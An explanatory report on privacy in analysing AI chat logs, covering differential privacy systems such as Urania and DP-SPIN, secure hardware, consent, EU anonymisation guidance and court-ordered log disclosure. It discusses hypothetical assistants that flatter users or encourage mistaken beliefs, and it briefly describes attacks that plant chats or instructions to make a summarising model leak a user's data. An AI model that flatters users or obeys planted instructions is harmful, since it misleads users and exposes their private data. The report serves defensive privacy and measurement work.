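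A history can identify someone even if it contains no text. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which four records of where and when a phone was used were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset. A record of labels could also identify someone. In its study of emotional use, OpenAI used 25 classifiers and calculated changes for people active on at least 14 days, which gives at least 350 daily rates per person. Most would be zero for a typical user. People with unusually high rates would have the most distinctive records, and the labels also reveal the most about them. OpenAI did not publish these records, but anyone with access to them might be able to recognise a person whose habits they knew.

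Text makes it even easier to link a person's records from two periods. In one test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts by date and tried to match the earlier half to the later half. Across this and two other matching tasks, their methods found up to 68% of the correct matches at 90% precision, while older methods found almost none. Changing a user's identifier every month would therefore offer little protection if the text remained available.

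Repeated group results can also expose people. Suppose a company reports each month on the same 100 users, and 40 have a label for emotional dependence. One of the 100 publicly announces that they have closed their account. If the next report shows 39 out of 99, and nobody else's label has changed, readers can work out that the person who left had the label. This can happen even when both groups are well above the minimum size for reporting.

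Anthropic avoids this problem by drawing a new random sample for each study, so a reader can't assume that someone in one set of clusters is also in the next. It says it would revisit its assessment if it ran several studies on the same sample or followed users over time. The Imperial team's result does not cover such research either, because the team examined studies that did not connect a user's conversations.

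The risk depends on how much of each person's history a study needs. To test whether an assistant flatters some users more than others, software could label two conversations per account and keep only how many contain flattery (zero, one or two). Thousands of accounts would share each value, so the number alone wouldn't identify anyone. A study of how an assistant gradually becomes more flattering towards one person would need a much longer record, which would be much easier to trace back to that person.

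## Methods with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Exact totals can reveal one person's data even in a fairly large group, as when a total in a monthly report on 100 users changes by one after somebody leaves. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that the results would look much the same without any one person's data. Unlike Clio's filters, it doesn't rely on a model to detect descriptions that reveal too much.

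### What epsilon and delta limit

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A procedure M that involves chance is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the result can depend on one record. Leaving δ aside, a record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1 and about 22,000 times at ε = 10. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that your neighbour's record is in the data. After seeing a result, you could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if ε = 1, but to more than 99% if ε = 10.

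Delta (δ) allows a small probability that this limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of users. For example, a program that published each user's whole chat history with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. On a service with 100,000 users, it would still expose one user on average.

Anything computed only from a protected result has the same protection, so a language model can turn noisy counts into prose without weakening that protection. But when a company publishes several results from the same data, their epsilons add up to a total often called the privacy budget.

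Differential privacy doesn't prevent general conclusions, which readers can apply to individuals. If a study finds that an assistant flatters people who write in a certain style, a reader can infer that it probably flatters a colleague who writes that way, whether or not the colleague's chats were in the data.

### The noise needed to measure per-user divergence

A common way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, gives the usual rule for how much to add, which implies

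standard deviation of the noise = √2 × Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one person can change the count.

Among the 100,000 users in the earlier example, the assistant flatters about 1,000 users twice in world A and 3,250 in world B, a difference of 2,250. Each user adds at most one to the count of users flattered twice, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published count would be within three of the true count 95% of the time.

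The noise is much smaller than the variation between samples, which has a standard deviation of about 31 users in world A and 56 in world B. Even if the company chose ε = 0.01, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to 141 users, the two worlds would still be easy to tell apart.

To estimate how much users differ, researchers also need the average rate. They can calculate both from the number of users the assistant flattered in neither conversation, in one and in both. Adding a user changes only one of these counts, so the noise on each is still 1.4. Under a stricter definition, which replaces one user's data with another's, one count can fall while another rises, so Δ is 2 and the noise is 2.8. In world B, either amount of noise would typically change the estimated spread of 15 percentage points by less than a hundredth of a point.

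Labelling errors distort the count far more than the noise does. A classifier that catches 85% of flattery and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations would count about 1,690 users as flattered twice in world A, instead of 1,000. That error is nearly 500 times the standard deviation of the noise. A company that has reliable labels and decides in advance what to count can therefore publish a measure of per-user divergence with very little loss of accuracy.

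### Protecting one conversation or a whole user

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the guarantee for a user with k conversations weakens from ε to kε. At ε = 1, a user's five conversations can together make a result up to 148 times as likely, and 20 conversations can make it up to 485 million times as likely, a bound too loose to give meaningful protection.

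For example, a company might publish the number of conversations about leaving a small religious community, with noise of 1.4. The noise would hide whether any single conversation took place. But if one member had 50 of these conversations, they would raise the count by 50, and someone who knew roughly how many to expect from everyone else would notice.

The people who talk to an assistant most therefore get the weakest protection, and they are often the ones a study of per-user divergence is meant to find. Limiting how much each user can contribute solves this. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends protecting whole users as the safest default, according to a vendor's summary of its guidelines (Captain Compliance, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*).

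The count of users flattered twice already meets this standard, since each user adds at most one no matter how much they chat. But if the company repeated the study every month with the same users, their total ε would be 12 after a year.

### How Urania writes descriptions from protected keywords

Urania, a framework from Google, offers the formal privacy guarantee that Tamkin and colleagues considered difficult to provide for Clio's written descriptions. It does this by keeping the conversations from the model that writes the descriptions.

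Urania first needs a list of about 200 keywords. In one version, a language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, a private selection step keeps only those that enough conversations share, and a model then shortens the list. The keywords can also come from a public collection such as WildChat, and this uses none of the privacy budget.

As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and the software turns the summary into an embedding. A private version of k-means then finds cluster centres, adding noise so that no single conversation has much influence on where they are. The software assigns every conversation to the nearest centre but never releases these assignments.

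Next, the software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords from the list for each conversation. The software counts the keywords and adds noise to these counts too. An empty cluster can pass the minimum by chance and receive random keywords.

Finally, a model writes a title and a description from the cluster's most frequent keywords. The model never receives the chats, so it cannot copy details from them, even if someone has planted instructions in a chat.

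The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, plus the epsilon for the keyword list if the list comes from private chats. The epsilon for the keyword counts does not grow with the number of clusters, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster.

### Urania compared with a simplified Clio

Anthropic had not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version and ran it and Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the simplified version's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. They also had a language model choose which system's description better fit individual conversations.

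| Total ε | Topics that Urania matched | Model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No noise | 91% | Not reported |

The ε totals include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. With the noise turned off, Urania matched 91% of topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise rather than the keywords. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting, ε = 5, allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely.

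When ε fell from 17 to 14, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of the topics it had matched. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. That would be a serious problem for studying unusual conversations, which seem the most likely to be left out.

The model's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. When the model rated each description separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-like system placed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge this loss of detail more harshly than a model does.

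Their test of resistance to attack was small. They created 99 harmless synthetic conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, and ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. A simple detector used the descriptions to predict whether that conversation had been included. It scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the Clio-like system, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

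With 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also used ε = 21, at which the guarantee allows one conversation to make a result more than a billion times as likely. Urania's low score is therefore weak evidence about the benefit of the guarantee. The detector was also a weak attacker that planted no conversations.

The design itself is better evidence. An attacker using a method like CLIOPATRA could still fill a cluster with planted chats and influence its keywords. But the target's chat would add at most five keywords from the list, and at a low ε the noise would hide them. A secret such as an API key would almost certainly not appear, because a term has to occur in many conversations to get onto the list.

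By 2026, Google had used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04, far lower than in the original tests. Large clusters make such a low ε easier to achieve. Even if the whole budget went to a single count, Laplace noise at ε = 0.04 would have a standard deviation of about 35 conversations, while the roughly 800 clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations each.

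The guarantee covers individual conversations, so it is weaker for people with several in the sample. Someone with ten would be protected at ε = 0.4, which is still strong, and someone with 100 at ε = 4. Tucker-Ray and colleagues write that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. This overstates the guarantee, because differential privacy only limits how much a conversation can change the probability of any given output.

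A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object or asked for small changes to an earlier image. All the questions concern users' requests, but the same method could count how often the assistant flattered people.

### Semantic plans and protection for whole users

Urania finds different clusters in each dataset, which makes it hard to compare months. Razeghi's method, DP-SPIN, starts from a fixed list of concepts drawn from public or separate data. For a study of an assistant, the list might include "praises the user's plan" and "points out a risk".

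The software gives each text a few concepts (up to three in the main tests), with weights that add up to at most 1. To protect whole users, it adds up the weights from all of a user's texts and scales them down if the total exceeds a limit B:

scaled weights = B × weights / max(B, total weight)

With B = 1, a user with 40 conversations can contribute no more than a user with one. The software then sums all users' weights, adds noise and publishes the ten concepts with the highest noisy totals. Razeghi calls this list a semantic plan.

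A language model writes the summary from the plan alone. Because a private summary can still be wrong, a checking program rejects any draft that mentions a concept outside the plan, misstates a number or reverses a comparison. After too many failures, the software fills in a template instead.

Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews. The privacy guarantee covered whole users in the two sets of reviews. Adding noise to every concept and then choosing the top ten preserved nearly all of the weight of the true top ten. An alternative, which chooses the concepts privately and adds noise only to those, did worse when ε was small.

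Razeghi also built a version of Urania with public keywords and compared it with DP-SPIN at ε = 1. A language model rated how well each summary matched the data it was written from. DP-SPIN scored between 4.67 and 5 out of 5 on the three datasets, and the Urania-like system scored between 3.67 and 4. But the Urania-like summaries scored the same or slightly higher for insight, and summaries based on a simple noisy keyword count got perfect scores for matching their data. There were only three summaries for each method and dataset, and the ratings don't show which method described the original texts best.

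Razeghi relies on proofs to show resistance to attack. A related experiment added invented records about one known concept to the data. The concept rarely appeared in the plan when there were few such records, and more often as their number grew. The noise that hides one person's data also hides small groups.

Protecting whole users doesn't by itself measure how they differ. With two conversations per user and B = 1, a user whom the assistant flattered in one conversation would add half a point to "flattery". The total would give an average of 10% in both world A and world B. To distinguish the two worlds, the list would need a concept that describes a user's whole record, such as "flattered in both conversations".

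### Small groups and repeated questions

Urania's private selection step publishes a topic only if its number of users plus noise exceeds a cut-off. If each user can contribute one topic, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, the cut-off is 14 by the formula that Liu and colleagues give. A topic with 20 users would then appear 99.8% of the time, and one with five users about once in 30,000 attempts. If each user could contribute ten topics, the cut-off would rise to 132.

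In the earlier example of 300 users with mistaken beliefs, this method would almost certainly hide all 60 topics, which have five users each. If researchers instead decided beforehand to count all 300 together, noise of 1.4 would hardly affect the result.

Narrower comparisons are harder to make under the same privacy guarantee. To account for differences in request mix, researchers might count the users flattered twice within each topic. In a topic with 500 users, they would expect about 5 such users in world A and 16 in world B. Noise of 1.4 would leave this difference visible. If each user could appear in ten topics, keeping the total ε at 1 would require noise of 14, which would hide the difference. Researchers could avoid this by using each person's data for only one topic, but they would then have fewer people per topic.

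These methods can't show how the assistant treated a single user, however extreme the case, because their results would look almost the same without that user's data.

The budget also limits how many questions researchers can ask. Splitting a total ε of 1 evenly across 100 counts leaves 0.01 for each, which raises the standard deviation of the Laplace noise from 1.4 to 141. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, would need a standard deviation of only about 53 for a total ε just under 1, if researchers accept a δ of one in a million. Either amount of noise would be acceptable when measuring a difference of 2,250 users, but not a difference of 11.

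This makes open-ended exploration difficult, because each time researchers reworded a question, as Anthropic's teams do with Clio, the new results would use up more of the privacy budget. They could save the budget for the final run by testing the wording on public conversations first, though that test would be imperfect.

### Adding noise on the user's phone

None of this protects users from the company that holds the chats. One way to protect them is to add noise to the data before it leaves the phone. According to Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, this ensures that Apple's servers never receive clear data.

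Apple uses this method to learn which prompts are popular in Genmoji, its tool for creating custom emoji. It checks randomly chosen phones for a certain piece of a prompt, and each phone sends back either the true answer or a random one. Hundreds of people have to use the same term before Apple can discover it.

Emails are too long for this method, so Apple generates synthetic emails and sends their embeddings to phones. Each phone compares them with a few of the user's recent emails and reports the closest match, again with noise added. Apple learns which synthetic emails are most typical without collecting real ones. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics take part. Apple's post doesn't give a value for ε.

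Adding noise on every phone makes the total much less accurate. Suppose 100,000 phones each report whether the assistant flattered its user twice. At ε = 1, each phone can send the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27%. After correcting for the false answers, the noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 300 users, compared with 1.4 when the company adds noise once to the total.

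The difference of 2,250 between worlds A and B would still be clear. But with only 1,000 users, the difference would be about 22 and the noise about 30, so researchers could not tell the worlds apart. The phone would also have to do the labelling, probably with a smaller and less accurate model.

### What secure hardware adds

Google has used a method that adds as little noise as a central count but also protects users' data from Google itself. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google learns what people record in Recorder, its transcription app for Pixel phones, without reading the transcripts.

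The system uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the company running the server can't look inside. The hardware can prove which program is running there. Phones whose owners have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting encrypt some transcripts and upload them. Inside the protected area, Google's open Gemma 3 model assigns each transcript a topic, and the software adds noise to the totals before releasing them.

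*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the phone controls what happens to its data. The phone attaches a list of permitted programs to each upload, and a key service, which also runs on secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's code and the list are in a public log, which outsiders can compare with the published source code. The key service also limits how often each upload can contribute to a result, so Google can't average out the noise by repeating an analysis.

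Every step that uses private data needs this protection, even one that only chooses a setting. Cheu and colleagues give the example of Alice, who belongs to a group called "normal" and may also belong to one called "embarrassing". The software bases the amount of noise on the 83rd percentile of the number of groups each person belongs to. An attacker adds 82 fake people who belong to one group and 17 who belong to two. Alice is then 83rd when the 100 people are ranked by number of groups, so the setting reveals whether she belongs to the embarrassing group. Google therefore chooses the setting with a differentially private method.

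Google's two accounts differ on what the guarantee protects. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as ε = 1 for each user, while Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate record. The two descriptions would be equivalent if every phone uploaded only once during a study. If a phone uploaded five times and all five counted, the guarantee for its owner would be only ε = 5.

Secure hardware has weaknesses too. Google's system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that researchers regularly find new side-channel vulnerabilities. Google's system also relies on the hardware's manufacturer not to cooperate with Google against users.

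Their solution is to add encryption that lets the server combine data from many phones without decrypting any of it. Small groups of phones hold pieces of information that unlock only the noisy total. Individual data then stays safe even if the hardware fails. However, a model on the server can't read an encrypted chat, so the phone has to do the labelling. Google plans to use this method for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content.

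Adding an encrypted identifier to each upload may be the most useful development for studying per-user divergence. Cheu and colleagues had planned this but not yet built it in 2025. Software inside the protected area would use the identifier to group each user's records. It could then count how many users the assistant flattered twice and release only the noisy total, without showing Google which conversations belonged to the same person.

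This would work best for data that otherwise stays on the phone, like Recorder's transcripts. ChatGPT and Claude store chats so that users can return to them and the memory feature can use them. Secure hardware could stop researchers from reading those chats during a study, but the company would still have the stored copies, and its staff may be able to open them for other purposes, such as enforcing its rules.

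## Consent, data protection law and the use of the same tools on individual accounts

Keeping published results anonymous does not determine what else a company may do with the underlying chats. Anthropic, for instance, uses Clio both to study users as a group and to find accounts that break its rules.

### From studying users to enforcing rules

Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its research with Clio will look only at broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". The same document mentions a different version of the tool for safety work, whose results a small number of authorised staff can link to accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, safety runs leave out the minimum group size and the privacy auditor so that staff can identify the accounts and act against them.

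There is a good case for using Clio to investigate individual accounts. In one investigation, many accounts had asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have found nothing. Clio grouped the conversations into one cluster, and Anthropic staff investigated the accounts and removed them for coordinated abuse. Clio also exposed accounts reselling access to Claude. Because it compares meaning rather than exact wording, it can find networks that simpler text matching would miss.

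Anthropic does not automatically punish people for being in a cluster, because a cluster can include conversations that don't belong there. In the 2024 accuracy tests, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong, so an automatic ban on a cluster of 1,000 accounts with one conversation each could affect about 30 people whose chats were about something else.

Research and safety runs can draw on the same stored chats, and Anthropic can change the settings and access rules that separate them, so the worry is that the purpose of the analysis will expand. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic selected conversations that related even loosely to US politics or voting. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further runs, some manual review and the removal of accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work such as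 writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. A company may reasonably have such a rule, but a government could use the same procedure to find its critics.

At least one limit on Clio has already changed. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed its lack of geographic analysis as a protection against misuse that could threaten privacy or civil liberties. Anthropic's study of the 2026 midterms, however, reported separate figures for the United States. National figures endanger hardly anyone, but the change shows that users cannot assume Clio's current limits are permanent.

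Anthropic also protects users by restricting access, limiting how much data it collects and keeps, and disclosing that the tool exists. It consulted civil society groups, whose concerns included government access to data. Disclosure lets people object to the policy, but they still can't see how staff apply it. If Anthropic regularly published how many safety runs it did and how many conversations its staff opened as a result, outsiders could at least tell whether this use was growing.

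### Who is included, and what they agreed to

The studies differ in whose data they use and in what those people had agreed to.

| Use of data | People included | Stated permission |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's published results, 2024 | Claude.ai users on Free and Pro plans | Anthropic's privacy policy |
| Clio's safety runs, 2024 | The same plans, plus some API traffic | Anthropic's terms and policies |
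| Outside research on Claude.ai, 2026 | Users on Free, Pro and Max plans | No separate opt-in stated |
| Outside research on Claude Code, 2026 | Users on the same three plans | Opt-in to the use of their data for model improvement |
| OpenAI's study of emotional use | Heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode and a random comparison group | OpenAI's data usage policy |
| OpenAI's survey in the same study | Users who answered a pop-up | Their choice to answer |
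| Anthropic Interviewer, since March 2026 | Free, Pro and Max users who take part | Their choice to take part |

Anthropic's published research leaves out business customers. The company explained in 2024 that it wanted to study individual use. Researchers can therefore study questions someone asks about a divorce from a free account at home, but may not be able to study the same person's questions about a spreadsheet at work.

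Permission to improve models is also different from permission to study people. A programmer who lets Anthropic train on their code may never have considered that an outside group would use it to measure how much time they save. A Claude.ai user who refuses training may still appear in a cluster, since Anthropic states the opt-in condition only for Claude Code. OpenAI's study of general ChatGPT use, by contrast, excluded people who had opted out of training.

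Requiring opt-in consent would respect users' wishes better, but it would bring back the bias of volunteer studies. For a simple count of topics, the intrusion is small and the bias could be serious, which favours a clear notice and an easy way to opt out. The argument for opt-out is weaker when a study records each person's emotional state.

OpenAI's survey came close to the second kind. Phang and colleagues linked the answers to internal user identifiers, then compared heavy users' answers with the labels on their conversations. Someone who answers a pop-up about whether ChatGPT is a friend has agreed to give an opinion, but it is less obvious that they have agreed to let software check it against what they said in private.

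Anthropic now allows itself a similar comparison. It uses the AI interviewer from its published interviews with professionals to survey ordinary Claude users as well. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine a participant's answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their Claude usage. It may also analyse one person's answers from several studies together to see how their views change. The wording could refer to summaries of groups of participants or of a single participant's chats. If a summary covers only one participant, this is account-level analysis, even if the software carefully removes names.

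Combining interviews with usage data would suit research on per-user divergence very well. If a participant described Claude as harsh, researchers could check whether Claude criticises them more than others who ask for similar things. But agreeing to an interview is a much smaller step than letting researchers analyse months of chats. Participants can already make choices about how Anthropic shares their answers, and Anthropic could easily add a separate question about their usage data.

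Experiments call for stricter consent than observation does, because they change what happens to people. Phang and colleagues consider it "problematic" to impose experimental conditions on ChatGPT users without informed consent. They ran their four-week trial with volunteers and the approval of an ethics board. Consent also let them examine the volunteers' conversations much more closely than those from ordinary use.

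This principle is hard to apply consistently. Companies routinely run A/B tests on their models and call it product development. If one version is warmer, the test could affect lonely users as much as a trial would. A sensible rule would depend on the likely effect on users rather than on what the company calls the test.

### Machine reading under European law

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers automated operations on personal data as well as manual ones. It therefore still applies when, as companies often stress, no person reads the chats. A chat stored under someone's account is normally personal data, so using a model to summarise it is processing personal data, even if the summary leaves out every name.

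Anonymising data also counts as processing, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB says a company therefore needs a legal basis for it, such as the user's consent or the company's own legitimate interests, and a further exemption if the data include special categories such as health. The exemption matters for tools like Clio because a large sample of chats is bound to include some about illness.

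The EDPB presumes that the original legal basis also covers anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. It is debatable whether a study of flattery shares a purpose with answering someone's question about a bakery. A company could argue that it does because the study improves the same service, but an outside group would find that harder to argue for its research on how users feel.

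Companies must also tell users that they will anonymize their personal data, and must not use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Deleting the original personal data immediately would strengthen a company's case for relying on legitimate interests, but this is rarely practical for an assistant because users want to return to old chats.

### Three tests of anonymity

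The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. A cluster description may be anonymous to a reader while the chats behind it remain personal data for the company. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?*, this relative standard is the biggest change from the authorities' previous opinion, from 2014.

For the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. OpenAI's labels are tied to internal user identifiers, so they are almost certainly personal data for OpenAI, even if nobody there knows who the users are.

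The guidelines set out three tests. Data that pass all of them are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis.

Under the first, "no record isolation", the data must contain no combination of values unique to one person. A record includes everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so the longer a study follows someone, the more likely their record is to be unique. In OpenAI's study of emotional use, a heavy user's record could hold daily rates on 25 classifiers for 14 days or more, and would almost certainly fail. A table counting users whom the assistant flattered in none, one or both of two conversations would normally pass, since many people share each value.

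The second test, "no linkage", asks whether anyone can match the data to information held elsewhere about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey are likely to pass if they contain no demographic details. The survey answers that OpenAI tied to user identifiers fail this test within the company, because the identifiers make the match possible.

Data can fail the third, "no inference", even if they contain no individual records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager sees only how many team members chose each answer in a survey. If the whole team took part and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of it. A minimum group size would not prevent this. If a study reported that an assistant's logs showed signs of loneliness for all 50 members of a recognisable club, it would reveal this about each of them, even if the minimum were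 well below 50.

An inference fails the test only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. One way to check the last condition is to produce the results twice, with and without the person's record. If the inference works equally well both times, it doesn't come from that person's data. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

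A theoretical attack doesn't make data personal if nobody is reasonably likely to carry it out. In judging that likelihood, companies may consider the attack's cost, the time it takes and the technology available. The EDPB warns them against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, but lets them weigh the effort against the value of what the attacker would learn. Anthropic makes this permitted kind of argument when it says that planting conversations in Clio would cost far more than it is worth.

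The EDPB also considers how reliable an attacker's inferences are. In another of its examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful attack. The cautious attacker in the CLIOPATRA experiments has a stronger case because they know which answers to trust. Success against one person is enough, so a low average rate of leaks is no defence. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to manage this on the live system remains in dispute.

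The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes partners, friends and colleagues, who may know things about a user that no web search would reveal. Anthropic bases its threat model on the three tests, but assumes an attacker who has only publicly available information. Anthropic has published the clusters, so a user's friends can read them. They would still have to know or guess that the random sample included the user's conversation, which makes a confident match difficult.

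The guidelines the EDPB adopted on 7 July 2026 are still a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says that the public can comment until 30 October. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that parallel talks on a wider EU reform, the Digital Omnibus, have touched on the definition of personal data. Even if the rules stayed the same, a company would have to repeat its assessment from time to time, because AI is making re-identification easier.

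### Chat logs in the New York Times case

A court can order a company to hand over stored chats even if the company promised to use them only for other purposes. This happened to OpenAI after The New York Times and other publishers sued it for copyright infringement.

The publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted real conversations as evidence. Law360 reports that in June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein required OpenAI to continue preserving its logs despite the company's privacy concerns. The two sides then negotiated over a sample. OpenAI says the publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded conversations from business and API customers.

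OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million chats and hand over only the relevant ones. The publishers asked for all of them, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang agreed. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest could include letters to partners and questions about immigration status or personal finances.

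Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, Judge Wang had found three protections sufficient: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the parties could do with the material. One argument for including unrelated chats was that they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

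Sharing chats with lawyers who may read them only for the case is much less dangerous than releasing them publicly. Still, removing names often leaves enough clues to identify the author, and OpenAI raised the privacy risks of de-identified chats in court. OpenAI also uses de-identified chats in its own research, but in its replay tests, for example, software processed the conversations and people saw rates, while the publishers' side would receive the text.

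In a case brought by music publishers, a court also ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records of prompts and answers. OpenAI discusses that case in its objection and says it is different because Anthropic had offered the whole sample voluntarily.

A court could presumably also demand the labels a company has attached to its accounts. In a custody dispute, for example, the other side might want a year-long record of how often someone seemed emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A company that counts how many users show a pattern and then deletes the links to their accounts has no such record to hand over. Deleting the links reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because anyone who obtained the chats could label them again for about $0.50 per thousand chats, based on the 2024 cost estimate for Clio.

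### Harm to groups

Results that identify nobody can still hurt people by changing how others see a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as group privacy, in which totals reveal something sensitive about a community but nothing about any one member. Their own comparison of languages produced harmless findings, such as that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elderly care. But a finding that speakers of a minority language often asked about benefit fraud could harm those speakers, particularly if the classifier made more mistakes in that language.

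Larger groups make this problem worse. A cluster of 10,000 people protects each member's identity better than a cluster of 20, but a damaging claim about it affects 500 times as many people.

Tests of anonymity do little to protect people from conclusions drawn from anonymised records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's anonymised records show that people with certain attributes tend not to repay their loans, so the bank treats a new applicant with those attributes as high risk. The records can still be anonymous, because the applicant was never in them. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, so data protection law applies at that point, but it does not stop the bank from drawing general lessons from the records.

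Anthropic takes a similar view of patterns in large groups, and its threat model leaves group concerns to the design and approval of a study. It has a strong reason to keep such patterns visible, because only a comparison between groups could reveal, for example, that an assistant gives worse medical advice in one language than in another. If companies suppressed every unflattering result about a group, they would also hide evidence that the group was being treated badly. The design stage is a reasonable place to weigh these concerns, but in the 2026 pilot Anthropic's staff and the researchers did so, and the groups under study had no say. A speaker of the minority language might have suggested a fairer question, or noticed that the label mixed questions about claiming benefits with questions about fraud.

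### The user whom a study can count but not help

Suppose a study finds that an assistant has been encouraging mistaken beliefs in 300 users, some of whom are about to stop taking their medication. If the result is anonymous, the company can retrain the assistant but cannot warn those 300 people that the advice was wrong. It could send a notice to all its users, but most would ignore it.

The EDPB's definition makes this conflict hard to avoid. Offering help to a particular user means distinguishing that person from others and treating them differently. If a company can use a result to do this, the result is not anonymous for that company.

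One argument for tracing these users is that Anthropic already traces accounts that produce spam, and protecting a person in danger seems a better reason to do so. Phang and colleagues encourage companies to study their heaviest users closely. If a company does this and finds that some of them are being harmed, doing nothing for them individually is hard to justify.

Errors are one reason for caution. At the error rates in the earlier example of emotional attachment, a company would contact about 145 out of 100,000 users, about 100 of them wrongly. A message suggesting that they depend too much on a chatbot might only annoy some of them. Others might stop confiding in the chatbot, including people for whom it was a useful first step towards getting help.

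Efforts to help users could also become mixed up with enforcement against them. On the scale that Tamkin and colleagues used to check safety classifiers, a conversation about possible self-harm scores 4 out of 5 for concern, with the comment that it probably needs review, and an explicit threat of violence scores 5. The scale did not trigger action against accounts, but a single list based on such scores could easily contain both people who need support and people who may be dangerous. Someone in crisis has good reason to want different staff, with different powers, to handle the two groups.

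Many users can get help without being traced. The assistant, or a second model checking its replies, can respond to signs of danger during the conversation, as OpenAI does when it moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Researchers then learn only how often this happens. This approach works less well for problems that develop over months, when no single conversation looks alarming.

A company could offer a check on individual accounts that users turn on themselves. Software would compare a user's recent conversations with their older ones and show only that user whether the assistant had become more flattering or they had begun to rely on it more. The user could delete the result. But people who trust the assistant completely would have little reason to turn the check on.
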